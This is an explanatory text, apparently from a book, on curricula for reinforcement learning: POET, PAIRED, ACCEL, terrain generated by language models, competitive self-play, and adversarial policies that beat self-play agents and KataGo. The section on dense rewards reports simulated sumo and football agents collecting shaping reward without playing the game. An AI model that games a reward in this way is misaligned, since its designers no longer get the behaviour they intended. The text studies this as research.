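Several of these methods use BipedalWalker, a simple two-dimensional simulation from a public collection of test tasks. The walker has two legs, with motors at the hips and knees. Ten range finders measure the distance to the ground around it, and 14 other inputs describe its posture and movement. The courses can contain stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground.

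In POET's version, the reward at each step is

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor force)

If the walker falls, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

The formula has no term for obstacles, but the penalty for falling gives the walker a reason to stop in front of them. Suppose it has 20 points when it reaches a gap. It keeps them if it stops, but if it jumps, it either finishes with 230 or falls and ends with −80. Jumping has a higher expected score only if it succeeds more than about a third of the time, and a walker early in training succeeds far less often at a wide gap.

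### How POET works

POET keeps up to 20 terrains at once, each paired with its own agent. A few numbers describe each terrain, including its roughness and the ranges of its stump heights and gap widths, and a seed fixes the exact layout. The agents learn by evolution strategies rather than the policy-gradient methods described earlier. The algorithm makes 512 slightly altered copies of a policy's weights, runs each for an episode, and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored well.

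1. Once an agent scores at least 200 on its terrain, POET can copy that terrain and move some of its numbers up or down by a set amount, such as 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for gap width.
2. The agent from the original terrain tries each copy. POET discards the copy if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. POET ranks the remaining copies by novelty, which is the average distance between a copy's numbers and those of the five most similar terrains so far. It admits the most unusual ones first.
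4. Agents from the other terrains also try each new terrain, and the best performer becomes its agent. POET then applies the limits of 50 and 300 again.
5. Every agent continues to train on its own terrain.
6. At regular intervals, each agent tries the other terrains, both as it is and after one training step there. If it beats the agent already on a terrain, a copy takes over.
7. When there are more than 20 terrains, POET removes the oldest.

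In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch, almost on its knees. At iteration 400, POET made a version of that terrain with small stumps and put a copy of the crouching agent in it. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved this agent back to the flat terrain, where it replaced the crouching one.

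After 3,000 more iterations of training on flat ground, the upright gait scored 349. Without the transfer, the same amount of training left the crouching gait almost unchanged, with a score of 309. The reward had always favoured the upright gait, but the agent found it only by training on stumps. This is an example of Heess and colleagues' claim that harder terrain can make learning easier.

### Could simpler training have solved the same terrains?

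Wang and colleagues first trained new agents directly on each of several terrains that POET had created and solved. The agents started from random weights and used the same reward and the same evolution strategies. Each terrain had five runs of up to 16,000 training steps.

| Terrain created by POET | Best score in five direct runs | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 230 |
| Rough hills | 39.6 | 230 |
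| High stumps | 13.6 | 230 |
| Very large steps down | 24.0 | 230 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 | 230 |

The directly trained agents walked up to a difficult obstacle and froze. At a wide gap, one slowly lowered a foot into it and balanced there until time ran out.

The second control was a straight-line curriculum, which began with flat ground and moved towards one of POET's terrains. At each stage, each obstacle setting stayed the same or rose by one step. The agent moved on when it scored 200. Wang and colleagues graded the target terrains by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. In the standard hard version of the task, these values are 2, 3 and 1.

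The experiment used 18 target terrains, with five attempts at each. The curriculum often reached targets that met one condition but failed on those that met two or three. The distance between the target and the closest terrain it solved also grew significantly with each added condition (p < 0.01).

These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The researchers chose the targets from terrains that POET had already solved, and POET cannot be relied on to reach a target chosen in advance. Each curriculum run also got only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target's direct ancestors, which excludes the training POET was doing on other terrains at the same time. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. That is about 61,000 core-hours, nearly ten times Irpan's estimate for DeepMind's experiment.

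A third control is fairer because it used POET itself, without any transfer of agents between terrains. None of its three runs solved a terrain that met all three conditions, while all three normal runs did. In the normal runs, about half of the attempts to replace an agent succeeded. POET's advantage therefore came partly from moving agents between terrains. A later version, *Enhanced POET* (2020), aimed to keep inventing challenges without a built-in limit.

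### Regret as a measure of useful terrain

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit the scoring of this walker, and another task would need different ones. Regret is a more general measure. For a policy π on a terrain θ, it is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the policy gets:

regret(π, θ) = R(π*, θ) − R(π, θ)

Here R is the expected return and π* is the best possible policy for that terrain. The table gives an invented example of an agent that walks well but stops at every obstacle.

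| Terrain | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Low stumps | 290 | 20 | 270 |
| High stumps | 240 | 20 | 220 |
| Impassable wall | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Flat ground has no regret because the agent already does as well as possible there, and the wall has none because no agent could do better. Low stumps have the most regret. If the agent learns to clear them and its return there rises to 280, their regret falls to 10, and high stumps become the most useful terrain.

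Choosing the terrain where the agent does worst, a rule known as minimax, would not work as well. At first the agent does equally badly on the stumps and the wall, so the rule favors neither. Once the agent can jump, the rule selects only the wall.

### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second agent

No one knows the best achievable return on a newly made terrain. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it by training a second agent. The method, PAIRED, has three networks: the protagonist, the agent the researchers want to train; the antagonist, the second agent; and an adversary that designs the environment.

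1. The adversary chooses the settings of an environment, such as where the obstacles go.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it. The protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's return, so it can only improve its own.

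The adversary earns nothing if both agents fail, as they must on an impossible terrain, or if both succeed equally. Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but training may never reach one. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's skill, since a passable terrain that neither agent can cross yet earns the adversary nothing, just as an impossible one does.

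Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED mostly on mazes and also on a simulated one-legged hopper, but neither test involved terrain. On two mazes that people had designed and the agents had never seen, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained with a minimax adversary and 0% on both for agents trained on random layouts. In the hopper test, the adversary applied forces to the joints. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

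### ACCEL: editing terrain that is already useful

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) combined POET's random changes with regret. Its method, ACCEL, uses PPO to train one agent for all terrains and needs no network to design them.

1. ACCEL starts with simple terrains and stores those with high estimated regret.
2. The agent trains on a terrain from the store.
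3. ACCEL edits that terrain by raising or lowering one of eight settings, such as the maximum stump height.
4. The agent tries the edited terrain without learning from it. ACCEL stores the terrain if its estimated regret is high enough.

The estimate uses the advantages that PPO already calculates. ACCEL replaces negative advantages with zero and averages the result over the episode, so advantages of 4, −2, 1 and −3 give (4 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25. A high value means the agent often did better than its second network predicted, which suggests it still has something to learn on that terrain. The method assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, so terrain similar to useful terrain is probably useful too.

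The next table shows average returns on the walker after 30,000 PPO updates, with ten runs per method. PLR (prioritized level replay) also stores terrains with high estimated regret, but it finds them by random sampling and never edits them.

| Test course | PAIRED | Random terrain | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 206.5 | 261.9 | 304.1 | 318.1 |
| Mixed obstacles ("Hardcore") | −47.2 | 23.8 | 82.6 | 236.0 |
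| Stairs | −27.4 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 91.7 |
| Gaps | −68.2 | 11.0 | 46.2 | 133.3 |
| Stumps | −76.0 | −5.4 | 7.5 | 188.8 |
| Rough ground | −5.1 | 52.3 | 126.7 | 248.9 |
| Average | −2.9 | 61.1 | 102.5 | 202.8 |

PAIRED's agents could walk on the basic course but lost points on all the others. Parker-Holder and colleagues think the weaker methods struggled because much of the possible terrain was useless for learning, so their agents may have learned only to avoid falling.

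Part of ACCEL's lead over PLR came from starting with simple terrain. When it started with terrain from the full range of difficulty, its average was 140.9. Editing therefore accounts for about 38 points of the lead, and the simple start for another 62.

The same PPO agent trained directly on Hardcore courses scored 239, about the same as ACCEL's 236, so invented terrain was not necessary for those courses, which already vary and have obstacles of moderate size. ACCEL's advantage was a single policy that could also handle several more extreme courses.

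ACCEL used less than 0.5% of POET's simulated steps, according to the paper's results section. The paper's introduction gives 0.05%, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), which presents the same experiment, repeats the larger figure. Both methods produced terrains that met all three of POET's difficulty conditions, but on new terrains of that difficulty ACCEL's agent succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% for PLR. ACCEL's agent also rarely succeeded on courses built with the settings of six of POET's hardest terrains, where it faced a new layout in every trial. POET had trained a specialist for one fixed layout of each terrain.

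### Does it work for four-legged robots?

Researchers still test new methods on ACCEL's version of the walker, as in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Success there may not carry over to bodies that have more joints and move in three dimensions. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. The terrain had eight settings, including slope, stair height and gap width. Every method trained the same kind of PPO policy, with five seeds per robot, and each robot kept its own reward throughout.

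The table gives success rates for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour, where success means covering a set distance without falling. The random terrains are at a quarter of full difficulty. The structured terrains, such as regular stairs, trenches and waves, did not appear in training. "Level grid" is adapted from Rudin and colleagues' curriculum, and "easy terrain only" means random terrain at a tenth of full difficulty, with no curriculum.

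| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range at random | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Easy terrain only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Level grid | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Robots that had trained only on easy ground did as well on random terrain as those trained with the level grid, but clearly worse on structured terrain. Training on gradually harder ground therefore seems to help most with unfamiliar shapes.

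Gilewicz and colleagues ran 20 such comparisons, with four sets of test terrain for each robot. The level grid was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of them. ACCEL reached that standard in 11, PAIRED in one and the full random range in none. ACCEL's large lead on the two-legged walker did not carry over to these comparisons, where the simpler level grid did slightly better. These rankings apply to a fixed amount of training, and success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended.

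On random terrain, the Go1 robot's success rate ranged from 24.6% to 64.0% across the 14 methods, although they all used the same reward and learning algorithm. On the same test, another robot, Spot, ranged only from 14.1% to 17.9%, so better-chosen terrain does not help every robot equally.

### Terrain from building blocks and language models

Eight numbers can describe stairs and slopes but not a pile of rubble. Some recent generators build terrain from larger pieces. *PGTT* (2025) creates new layouts by placing straight stair segments, corners and flat tiles on a grid. People designed these pieces and the rules for which ones may lie next to each other.

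*GenTe* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) creates terrain for two-legged robots by using a vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input, to choose and combine pieces from a library. The library covers physical properties as well as shape, so the simulated ground can sink like soil or resist movement like water.

A language model can also write a program that generates the terrain. Eurekaverse, a system from 2024, trains policies on such terrains and bases the next round on the set that produced the best policy. In *FCTS*, Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that an overall score gives the language model too little information, because it does not show where the robot failed or what shape of ground caused the failure. Their method starts with a policy already trained on obstacle courses and builds a tree of improved versions.

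1. FCTS selects a saved policy to improve. It favours branches that have done well but also gives some priority to those it has seldom tried.
2. The policy attempts a fixed set of test terrains, 512 times each. FCTS finds the point where it most often stops and records the cause, the robot's orientation, a height map of the surrounding 8 by 8 metres and simulator images.
3. The language model uses this record to write three terrains. One reproduces the failure, one varies the shape of the ground while keeping the same difficulty for the robot, and one combines the two.
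4. The policy trains half on the new terrains and half on earlier ones from its branch, so that it does not lose old skills.
5. FCTS estimates how promising the new policy is by continuing its training along three temporary paths, with two rounds of new terrain on each.

For the first step, each branch gets a priority of

Q + c√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the best estimated progress along the branch, N and n count the visits to the parent policy and to the branch, and c sets the weight on exploration. With c = 0.3 and N = 4, a branch with Q = 0.6 and three visits gets 0.75, while one with Q = 0.5 and one visit gets 0.80. FCTS would try the second, although its results so far are worse.

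Parameswaran and colleagues tested the policies on simulated courses built from scans of real construction sites, which they had kept out of training. On a medium-difficulty course, FCTS succeeded in 85.8% of trials, compared with 28.4% for the strongest earlier method they tested. On a hard course, the figures were 44.7% and 14.9%. The policies also worked on a real four-legged robot.

They report that even training directly on a scan of the target site did not reliably produce a policy that could cross it, which resembles POET's result with direct training. Their method requires a lot of computation, though, because estimating the value of each new policy takes six training runs on top of the one that produced it. FCTS was limited to 24 hours, with several runs in parallel.

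### What people still decide

Designers chose POET's obstacle types and their limits. Stumps could be at most 5 high and gaps at most 10 wide, so difficulty would eventually have stopped rising. The body was also fixed, which limited how wide a gap any policy could jump. ACCEL and PAIRED also work within settings that people define. FCTS has more freedom because its language model writes programs, but the model draws on what people have written, and the researchers based its test terrains on standard categories of obstacle, such as boxes, gaps and narrow supports.

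These experiments changed the terrain but kept the reward the same, so they are cleaner evidence about the environment's effect than the 2017 results alone. POET's agents jumped gaps where directly trained agents froze, though both groups had the same reward formula, body and learning algorithm. The difference must come from the terrains the policies trained on, the transfers between them and the amount of training.

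As with learning progress, the fixed reward influenced the choice of terrain, because POET's limits and regret both depend on reward scores. Wang and colleagues suggested that a future version of POET could vary the reward along with the terrain. That would widen the range of tasks but make it harder to tell whether a new skill came from the terrain or the reward.

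## Can an opponent take the place of terrain?

POET and ACCEL still depend on obstacle types that people choose. An opponent that is also learning is a different source of difficulty. Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI observed that a highly capable agent normally needs a complex environment, which is hard to build. They argued that competition avoids this problem because each agent is part of the other's environment, so when one improves, the other faces a harder task even though the rules and arena stay the same. Behaviour can then become far more complex than the environment people designed. Their example is Go, which has simple rules and extremely complex strategies.

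They also argued that competition keeps the difficulty at the right level. An agent that plays an opponent of equal skill has a fair chance of winning, whether both are beginners or experts. Self-play, which trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself or of other agents in training, would then provide a curriculum without anyone ranking obstacles by difficulty.

### Four games

The team built four two-player games in the MuJoCo simulator and used two kinds of body, an ant and a humanoid. The ant has four legs and 8 motor-driven joints. The humanoid has 17 such joints, four fewer than DeepMind's. Each agent senses its own body and the position and joints of its opponent.

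| Game | Aim | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Two agents face each other, and each tries to reach the goal on the far side first | Winner +1000, loser −1000. If neither arrives, both get −1000 |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to reach the goal and a blocker tries to stop it | Runner +1000 or −1000. Blocker +1000 if it stops the runner and is still standing, 0 if it stops the runner but has fallen, −1000 if the runner gets through |
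| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of a round ring | Winner +1000, loser −1000. In a draw, both get −1000 |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to get a ball into a goal and a defender tries to stop it | Successful side +1000, other side −1000. The defender can earn two further rewards of 500 |

In Run to Goal and Sumo, agents receive the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat. They therefore have much less reason to play safe, as the walkers did when they stopped in front of a gap to avoid falling.

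### A dense reward that fades

The result of a game is a sparse reward, and an untrained humanoid has almost no chance of winning most of these games through random movements. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with their dense reward for standing and walking, and gradually replaced it with the reward for the result:

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)·I[t = T]·R

Here sₜ is the dense reward at step t, R is the reward for the result, and T is the last step of the game. I[t = T] is 1 at the last step and 0 otherwise. The weight α falls linearly from 1 to 0 early in training.

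In sumo, the humanoid's dense reward is 5 points per step for keeping its body high enough off the ground, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and some penalties for effort and impacts. Without those penalties, a humanoid standing 1 unit from the centre gets 4 points per step. The table shows its undiscounted reward over a hypothetical match of 200 steps.

| α | Each step before the last | Total if it wins | Total if it loses |
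|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 900 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

With α = 1, the result doesn't affect the reward, so the humanoid learns only to stand near the centre. With α = 0.5, a win is worth 1,000 points more than a defeat, and with α = 0, the reward depends only on the result.

The weight reached zero after 500 training rounds, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. The team puts this at about 10–15% of a typical run. Even 500 rounds is a lot of practice, about 205 million time steps at 409,600 per round.

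Two other settings suited a reward that comes only at the end. DeepMind estimated returns from short windows of experience, but OpenAI used whole games, so the result counted directly towards the estimates for earlier actions. The discount factor was 0.995, which makes a 1,000-point win 500 steps away worth about 82 points now. With a factor of 0.99, it would be worth about 7.

### What the agents learned

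In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise its hands, and the runner eventually learned to duck under them. Another agent had learned to create this obstacle, whereas people designed the platforms that DeepMind's walker learned to crouch under.

Sumo humanoids developed a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. In Run to Goal, ants used their legs to topple each other. The kicker learned to kick the ball high and moved quickly left and right near the ball, which seemed to fool the defender. The defender responded to these movements and used its arms and legs to block the ball.

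The rewards encouraged some of these skills more directly than others. While the dense reward lasted, it encouraged blocking by giving the blocker more when the runner was further from its goal. It also encouraged the kicker to move the ball forward, by penalizing the kicker's distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal. The sumo result directly rewards knocking an opponent down. No term rewarded ducking, feinting, sidestepping or using the head, so those count as emergent.

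As with DeepMind's humanoid, different seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour. The team shows the skills in videos but does not report how often each one appeared.

### Keeping the dense reward makes agents worse

To find out whether the skills came from competition or from the dense reward, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that received both rewards throughout. They tested these agents against the ones whose dense reward had faded, in Sumo and in Kick and Defend, with 800 games at each of several points in training. The agents with the faded reward won clearly more often.

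The agents that kept the dense reward learned to collect it. In sumo, they stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring. The defender stayed on its feet but did not defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

A rough calculation shows why fighting was unattractive. If a sumo humanoid can stand at the centre for 500 steps and then draw, its return with the dense reward is about 840, after discounting and the penalty for the draw. An attack that ends the match at once gains 1,000 points if it works and loses 1,000 if it fails, so it must succeed more than 92% of the time to be better than standing. Once the dense reward is gone, standing has a return of about −82, and an attack is better if it succeeds more than 46% of the time.

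The test shows that a dense reward can hold agents back if it lasts too long. It is weaker evidence that competition produced the skills, because both groups trained against opponents. A comparison with agents that had the same fading reward but a fixed opponent would have tested the role of competition more directly.

### Which opponent to train against

Training worked much better when each agent faced opponents drawn at random from older versions of the other agent, rather than always facing the latest version. Against the latest version, one agent often got ahead early and the other never recovered. The natural curriculum then failed because the two were no longer equally skilled.

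Training only against the latest opponent can also make an agent cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so an agent that always adapts to the latest opponent can keep switching from one to the next without becoming any harder to beat. Including older opponents in training helps because the agent has to keep beating strategies it has met before.

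Bansal and colleagues tested how far back in the opponent's training history to draw opponents from. They picked opponents uniformly at random from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the latest version. With v = 1,000 and δ = 0.5, the agent meets versions 500 to 1,000. They trained sumo agents with four values of δ and had them play each other. The table shows the average share of games won and lost; the rest were draws.

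| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of the history (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Later half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The humanoid learned best against opponents from the later half of the history, and the ant against opponents from the whole history. The team suggests this is because an untrained humanoid falls within a few steps and gives its opponent little to learn from. An untrained ant stays up and is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring. The right range of opponents therefore depends on the body, much as the right range of obstacles did for DeepMind's short-legged quadruped.

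The averages cover 30 points in training, but apparently from only one run for each value of δ. The ranking was therefore not a momentary fluctuation, but it might not hold with other seeds.

Researchers are still looking for better rules for choosing opponents. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, point out that choosing the latest, the best or a random past opponent sometimes fails to converge even in the simplest games. They instead train several agents at once and choose each agent's opponent from the group. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many randomly chosen past opponents are too weak or too strong to learn from. A common remedy is prioritised sampling, which draws on the whole history but favours the more challenging opponents.

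### Overfitting to an opponent

OpenAI's blog post *Competitive Self Play* describes agents that trained together for a very long time and developed policies precisely tailored to counter one opponent, which failed against others. This is the same problem as a gait that works only on flat ground, since both depend on the conditions the agent trained in.

Bansal and colleagues responded by training an ensemble of three policies together. In each game, a policy played against a current or earlier version of a random member of the group. At each point in training, the team used 800 games to compare the best of the three with the best of three policies each trained alone. The ensemble policy did significantly better with the humanoid body and about equally well with the ant. The researchers suspect that ants behave too similarly from one run to the next for the extra opponents to add much.

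Opponents in self-play did not provide all the variety the agents needed, so people still had to design a curriculum. In Kick and Defend, a kicker that always found the ball in the same place learned to kick only from there. When the positions of the ball and the players varied widely from the start, it did not learn to kick at all. The team solved this by starting with a little variation and gradually adding more, and used similar schedules in every game.

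### Balance in the wind

To test whether sumo skills were useful outside the game, the team put a sumo humanoid alone in the ring and pushed it with simulated wind. They set all its inputs about the opponent to zero. The humanoid had 50 steps to settle, and then a gust struck every 50 steps. Each gust weakened by 10% per step. The wind blew outwards from the centre in half the trials and inwards in the other half.

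The comparison agent was a humanoid that had learned to walk on its own, with the same type of network. The wind blew from behind or in front. The table shows the average number of steps before each agent failed, over 200 trials of up to 500 steps.

| Force of each gust | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo agent | 372 | 327 | 247 | 181 | 123 |
| Walking agent | 179 | 139 | 116 | 103 | 95 |

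At the weakest force, the sumo agent lasted about twice as long as the walking agents, but its advantage shrank as the wind got stronger. The blog post overstates the difference when it says that walking agents "would fall over immediately". At the weakest force, they lasted on average until after the third gust.

The result shows that wrestling taught a kind of balance that also helped against pushes that didn't come from an opponent. It doesn't show that an opponent is better than other sources of disturbance, because the walker had never learned to stand still or been pushed in training, while the sumo agent had practised both. A walker trained with random pushes, which designers often use for real robots, would have been a fairer comparison.

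### How much came from the opponent?

By competing with each other, agents learned to duck, dodge and charge in arenas where the designers had built no obstacles. But Bansal and colleagues called the dense reward crucial. It first encouraged agents to stand and walk, and competition built on those skills.

The rewards for the result also favoured some behaviours. If the defence succeeded, the defender in Kick and Defend got an extra 500 points for having touched the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end. The team added these because they gave "more realistic looking defending behaviors". This is ordinary reward shaping, so using the body to stop the ball is less clearly emergent than the runner's ducking.

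### Opponents that win without playing

OpenAI published its trained agents, which let other researchers test them. An agent that wins in self-play has beaten only the kinds of opponent that training produced. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for other kinds by keeping each published agent fixed and using PPO to train a new opponent to beat it. The new opponent could observe the published agent's behavior but had no access to its network.

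Each of these adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the at least 680 million used to train their opponents. Against the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, while the normal blocker won 47%. Yet the adversary never stood up; it fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner often lost its balance and fell without being touched.

The researchers then tested whether the runner was reacting to what it sensed. They fixed its inputs about the opponent's position at a typical starting value, so it could no longer tell where the opponent was.

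| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Senses the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Does not sense the opponent | 78% | 1% |

Losing this information hurt the runner against a normal blocker but almost completely protected it from the adversary. The adversary was winning by putting its body in positions that made the runner's network choose bad actions. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the same runner, so unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the adversary's success.

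A difference in the rules may help explain why self-play had not exposed this weakness. OpenAI gave a fallen blocker 0 points even if it stopped the runner, while Gleave and colleagues counted any stopped runner as a win for the blocker. OpenAI's blockers therefore had a reason to stay on their feet, and the runner seldom faced a skilful opponent on the ground. The result still counts as a failure by the runner, since it would have lost 1,000 points under either rule.

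The attack was less effective in sumo, where an adversary that falls down loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three published humanoids fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. It did poorly against ants. Gleave and colleagues link this to the opponent having fewer inputs to influence, since an ant has 15 numbers for joint positions and a humanoid has 24. The ant's four legs probably also help by making it harder to unbalance.

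These results limit the claim that a stronger opponent makes the world harder. That claim works best if players can be ranked in a single order, so that a player who can beat a stronger opponent can also beat a weaker one. Here the normal blocker usually beat the runner that could not sense it, that runner nearly always beat the adversary, and the adversary usually beat the original runner. Self-play makes the world harder only in the ways that past opponents have explored. The original runner had learned to run and duck, but its skill was narrower than its self-play results suggested.

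Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) used a stronger method against the same published agents and won significantly more games than earlier attacks in Kick and Defend and humanoid sumo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found the weakness outside simulated bodies too, in KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play. One adversary won all 1,048 games against a version that did not search ahead and 95.7% against a version that searched extensively, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. OpenAI had used Go as its example of how much complexity competition can produce.

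### Can more varied opponents fix the weakness?

The simplest defence is to train the agent further against the adversary that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent made this less severe, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

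Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The researchers were somewhat encouraged, because confusing the runner without touching it no longer seemed to work.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tried to prepare an agent for adversaries it had not met by training it against a population of opponents that differed only in their random seeds. They used two games much simpler than humanoid contests. One was laser tag on a grid, and in the other an agent had to work out which of two landmarks was its opponent's target.

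In laser tag, an adversary needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent that had faced 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. However, the defence took about 81 times as much training because the 80 opponents also had to be trained, and adversaries that kept training eventually won on average. In the landmark game, two opponents gave as much protection as 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, defending wrestling humanoids could take a lot of training, but they did not measure how much.

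*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) changes the speed of learning instead of the number of opponents. The method trains an agent and an adversary together, but the adversary learns much faster, so at each stage the agent faces something close to the strongest attack on its current policy. If both learn at the same speed, each keeps adapting to an opponent that has already changed, and training can swing back and forth.

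The team proved that, averaged over training, this method approaches the policy with the best worst-case result. The proof assumes that the policy stores separate action probabilities for each state, which is impossible for a humanoid with continuous joint angles. In tests on simulated sumo robots, attackers did less well against agents trained this way than against those trained by self-play or against a mixture of past opponents. This is evidence that training can reduce the weakness, though a new attacker could still find other weaknesses.

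### The game limits the skills

Self-play is still used to train simulated bodies. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained ants for sumo and fencing, robot arms for air hockey and humanoids for boxing. Every 2,000 updates, they added a copy of the current policy to a pool of opponents. Agents faced the latest copy in 60–80% of episodes, with the rest split equally among earlier copies. Agents thus trained mostly against recent opponents without forgetting how to play against older ones.

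Their policy has two levels, rather like DeepMind's split network. The upper level observes both players and chooses one of five or six skills every ten steps. The lower level controls the motors and receives only the chosen skill and readings from its own body. The game influences which movements are useful, but the designers also encouraged variety by adding a term to the lower level's reward that favours skills a separate network can tell apart.

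The final ant policy lost two of 20 sumo matches against human players. The team then replaced the upper level with a person pressing buttons. Five people, two of them authors, used the sumo skills to steer the ant through a maze and to push a cube, and used the boxing skills to steer a humanoid through a maze. They succeeded in at least 84% of trials on each task after at most five minutes of practice, and the team did not train the lower-level policy any further. This supports OpenAI's earlier finding that skills learned in a contest can be useful outside it, although here people decided which skill to use and when.

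OpenAI argued in its 2017 blog post that when people design a task for each skill, the problems they can think of limit how complex the behaviour becomes. Self-play was meant to remove that limit. Rho and colleagues found that the game still limits behaviour, because agents learn only the skills it requires. Their boxing humanoid, for example, is unlikely to learn to handle objects with its fingers. For the same reason, an agent that practises sumo on a flat floor can learn to charge, dodge and keep its balance, but has no reason to learn to jump over a gap.

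## Does competition still work with harder games and real robots?

OpenAI's 2017 humanoids needed a dense reward until they could stand and walk. After that, rewarding only the result of the match was enough. Later researchers tried competition with teams, movable objects and more complicated bodies. Most had to supplement the reward for winning, and how much they added depended largely on how hard the body was to control.

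### Football with three controls

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, made movement very easy to control so that they could study teamwork. Each player, built at DeepMind, is a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It can push itself forwards or backwards, turn, and jump, and it kicks by spinning until an arm hits the ball. Players pass through one another, so there are no tackles. Two teams of two play until someone scores or 45 seconds run out.

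Players that move at random seldom score, so the team added two dense rewards, one for moving towards the ball and one for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. With the wrong weights, such rewards can spoil the game, since a player that earns too much for running to the ball has little reason to leave it to a teammate. OpenAI had dealt with this problem by fading out its dense reward on a fixed schedule. Liu and colleagues instead let the weights evolve. Each agent learns from its own mixture,

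r = α₁ × (goal scored) + α₂ × (goal conceded) + α₃ × (speed towards the ball) + α₄ × (speed of the ball towards the goal)

and an algorithm called population-based training adjusts the four weights during training.

1. A population of 32 agents learns at the same time. Each match uses four of them, picked at random.
2. The results update each agent's Elo rating, a scale from chess. An agent rated d points below another has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).
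3. From time to time, the algorithm compares an agent with another one picked at random. If the first agent's expected win rate is below 47%, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 points, it takes over the other's network.
4. It also takes over about half of the other agent's settings, including reward weights, and a few of these then change slightly at random.

A set of reward weights therefore spreads if the agents that train with it win matches. In the experiments, the weight on running to the ball soon fell relative to the others. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank almost to nothing at first, then grew again towards the end, so the agents learned to attack before learning to defend.

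At first both teammates chased the ball, but later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. The researchers also tested one agent in a fixed situation, with the ball at its feet, two opponents ahead and a teammate to one side. After 5 billion training steps, it completed no passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56. The reward has no term for passing, so passing counts as emergent.

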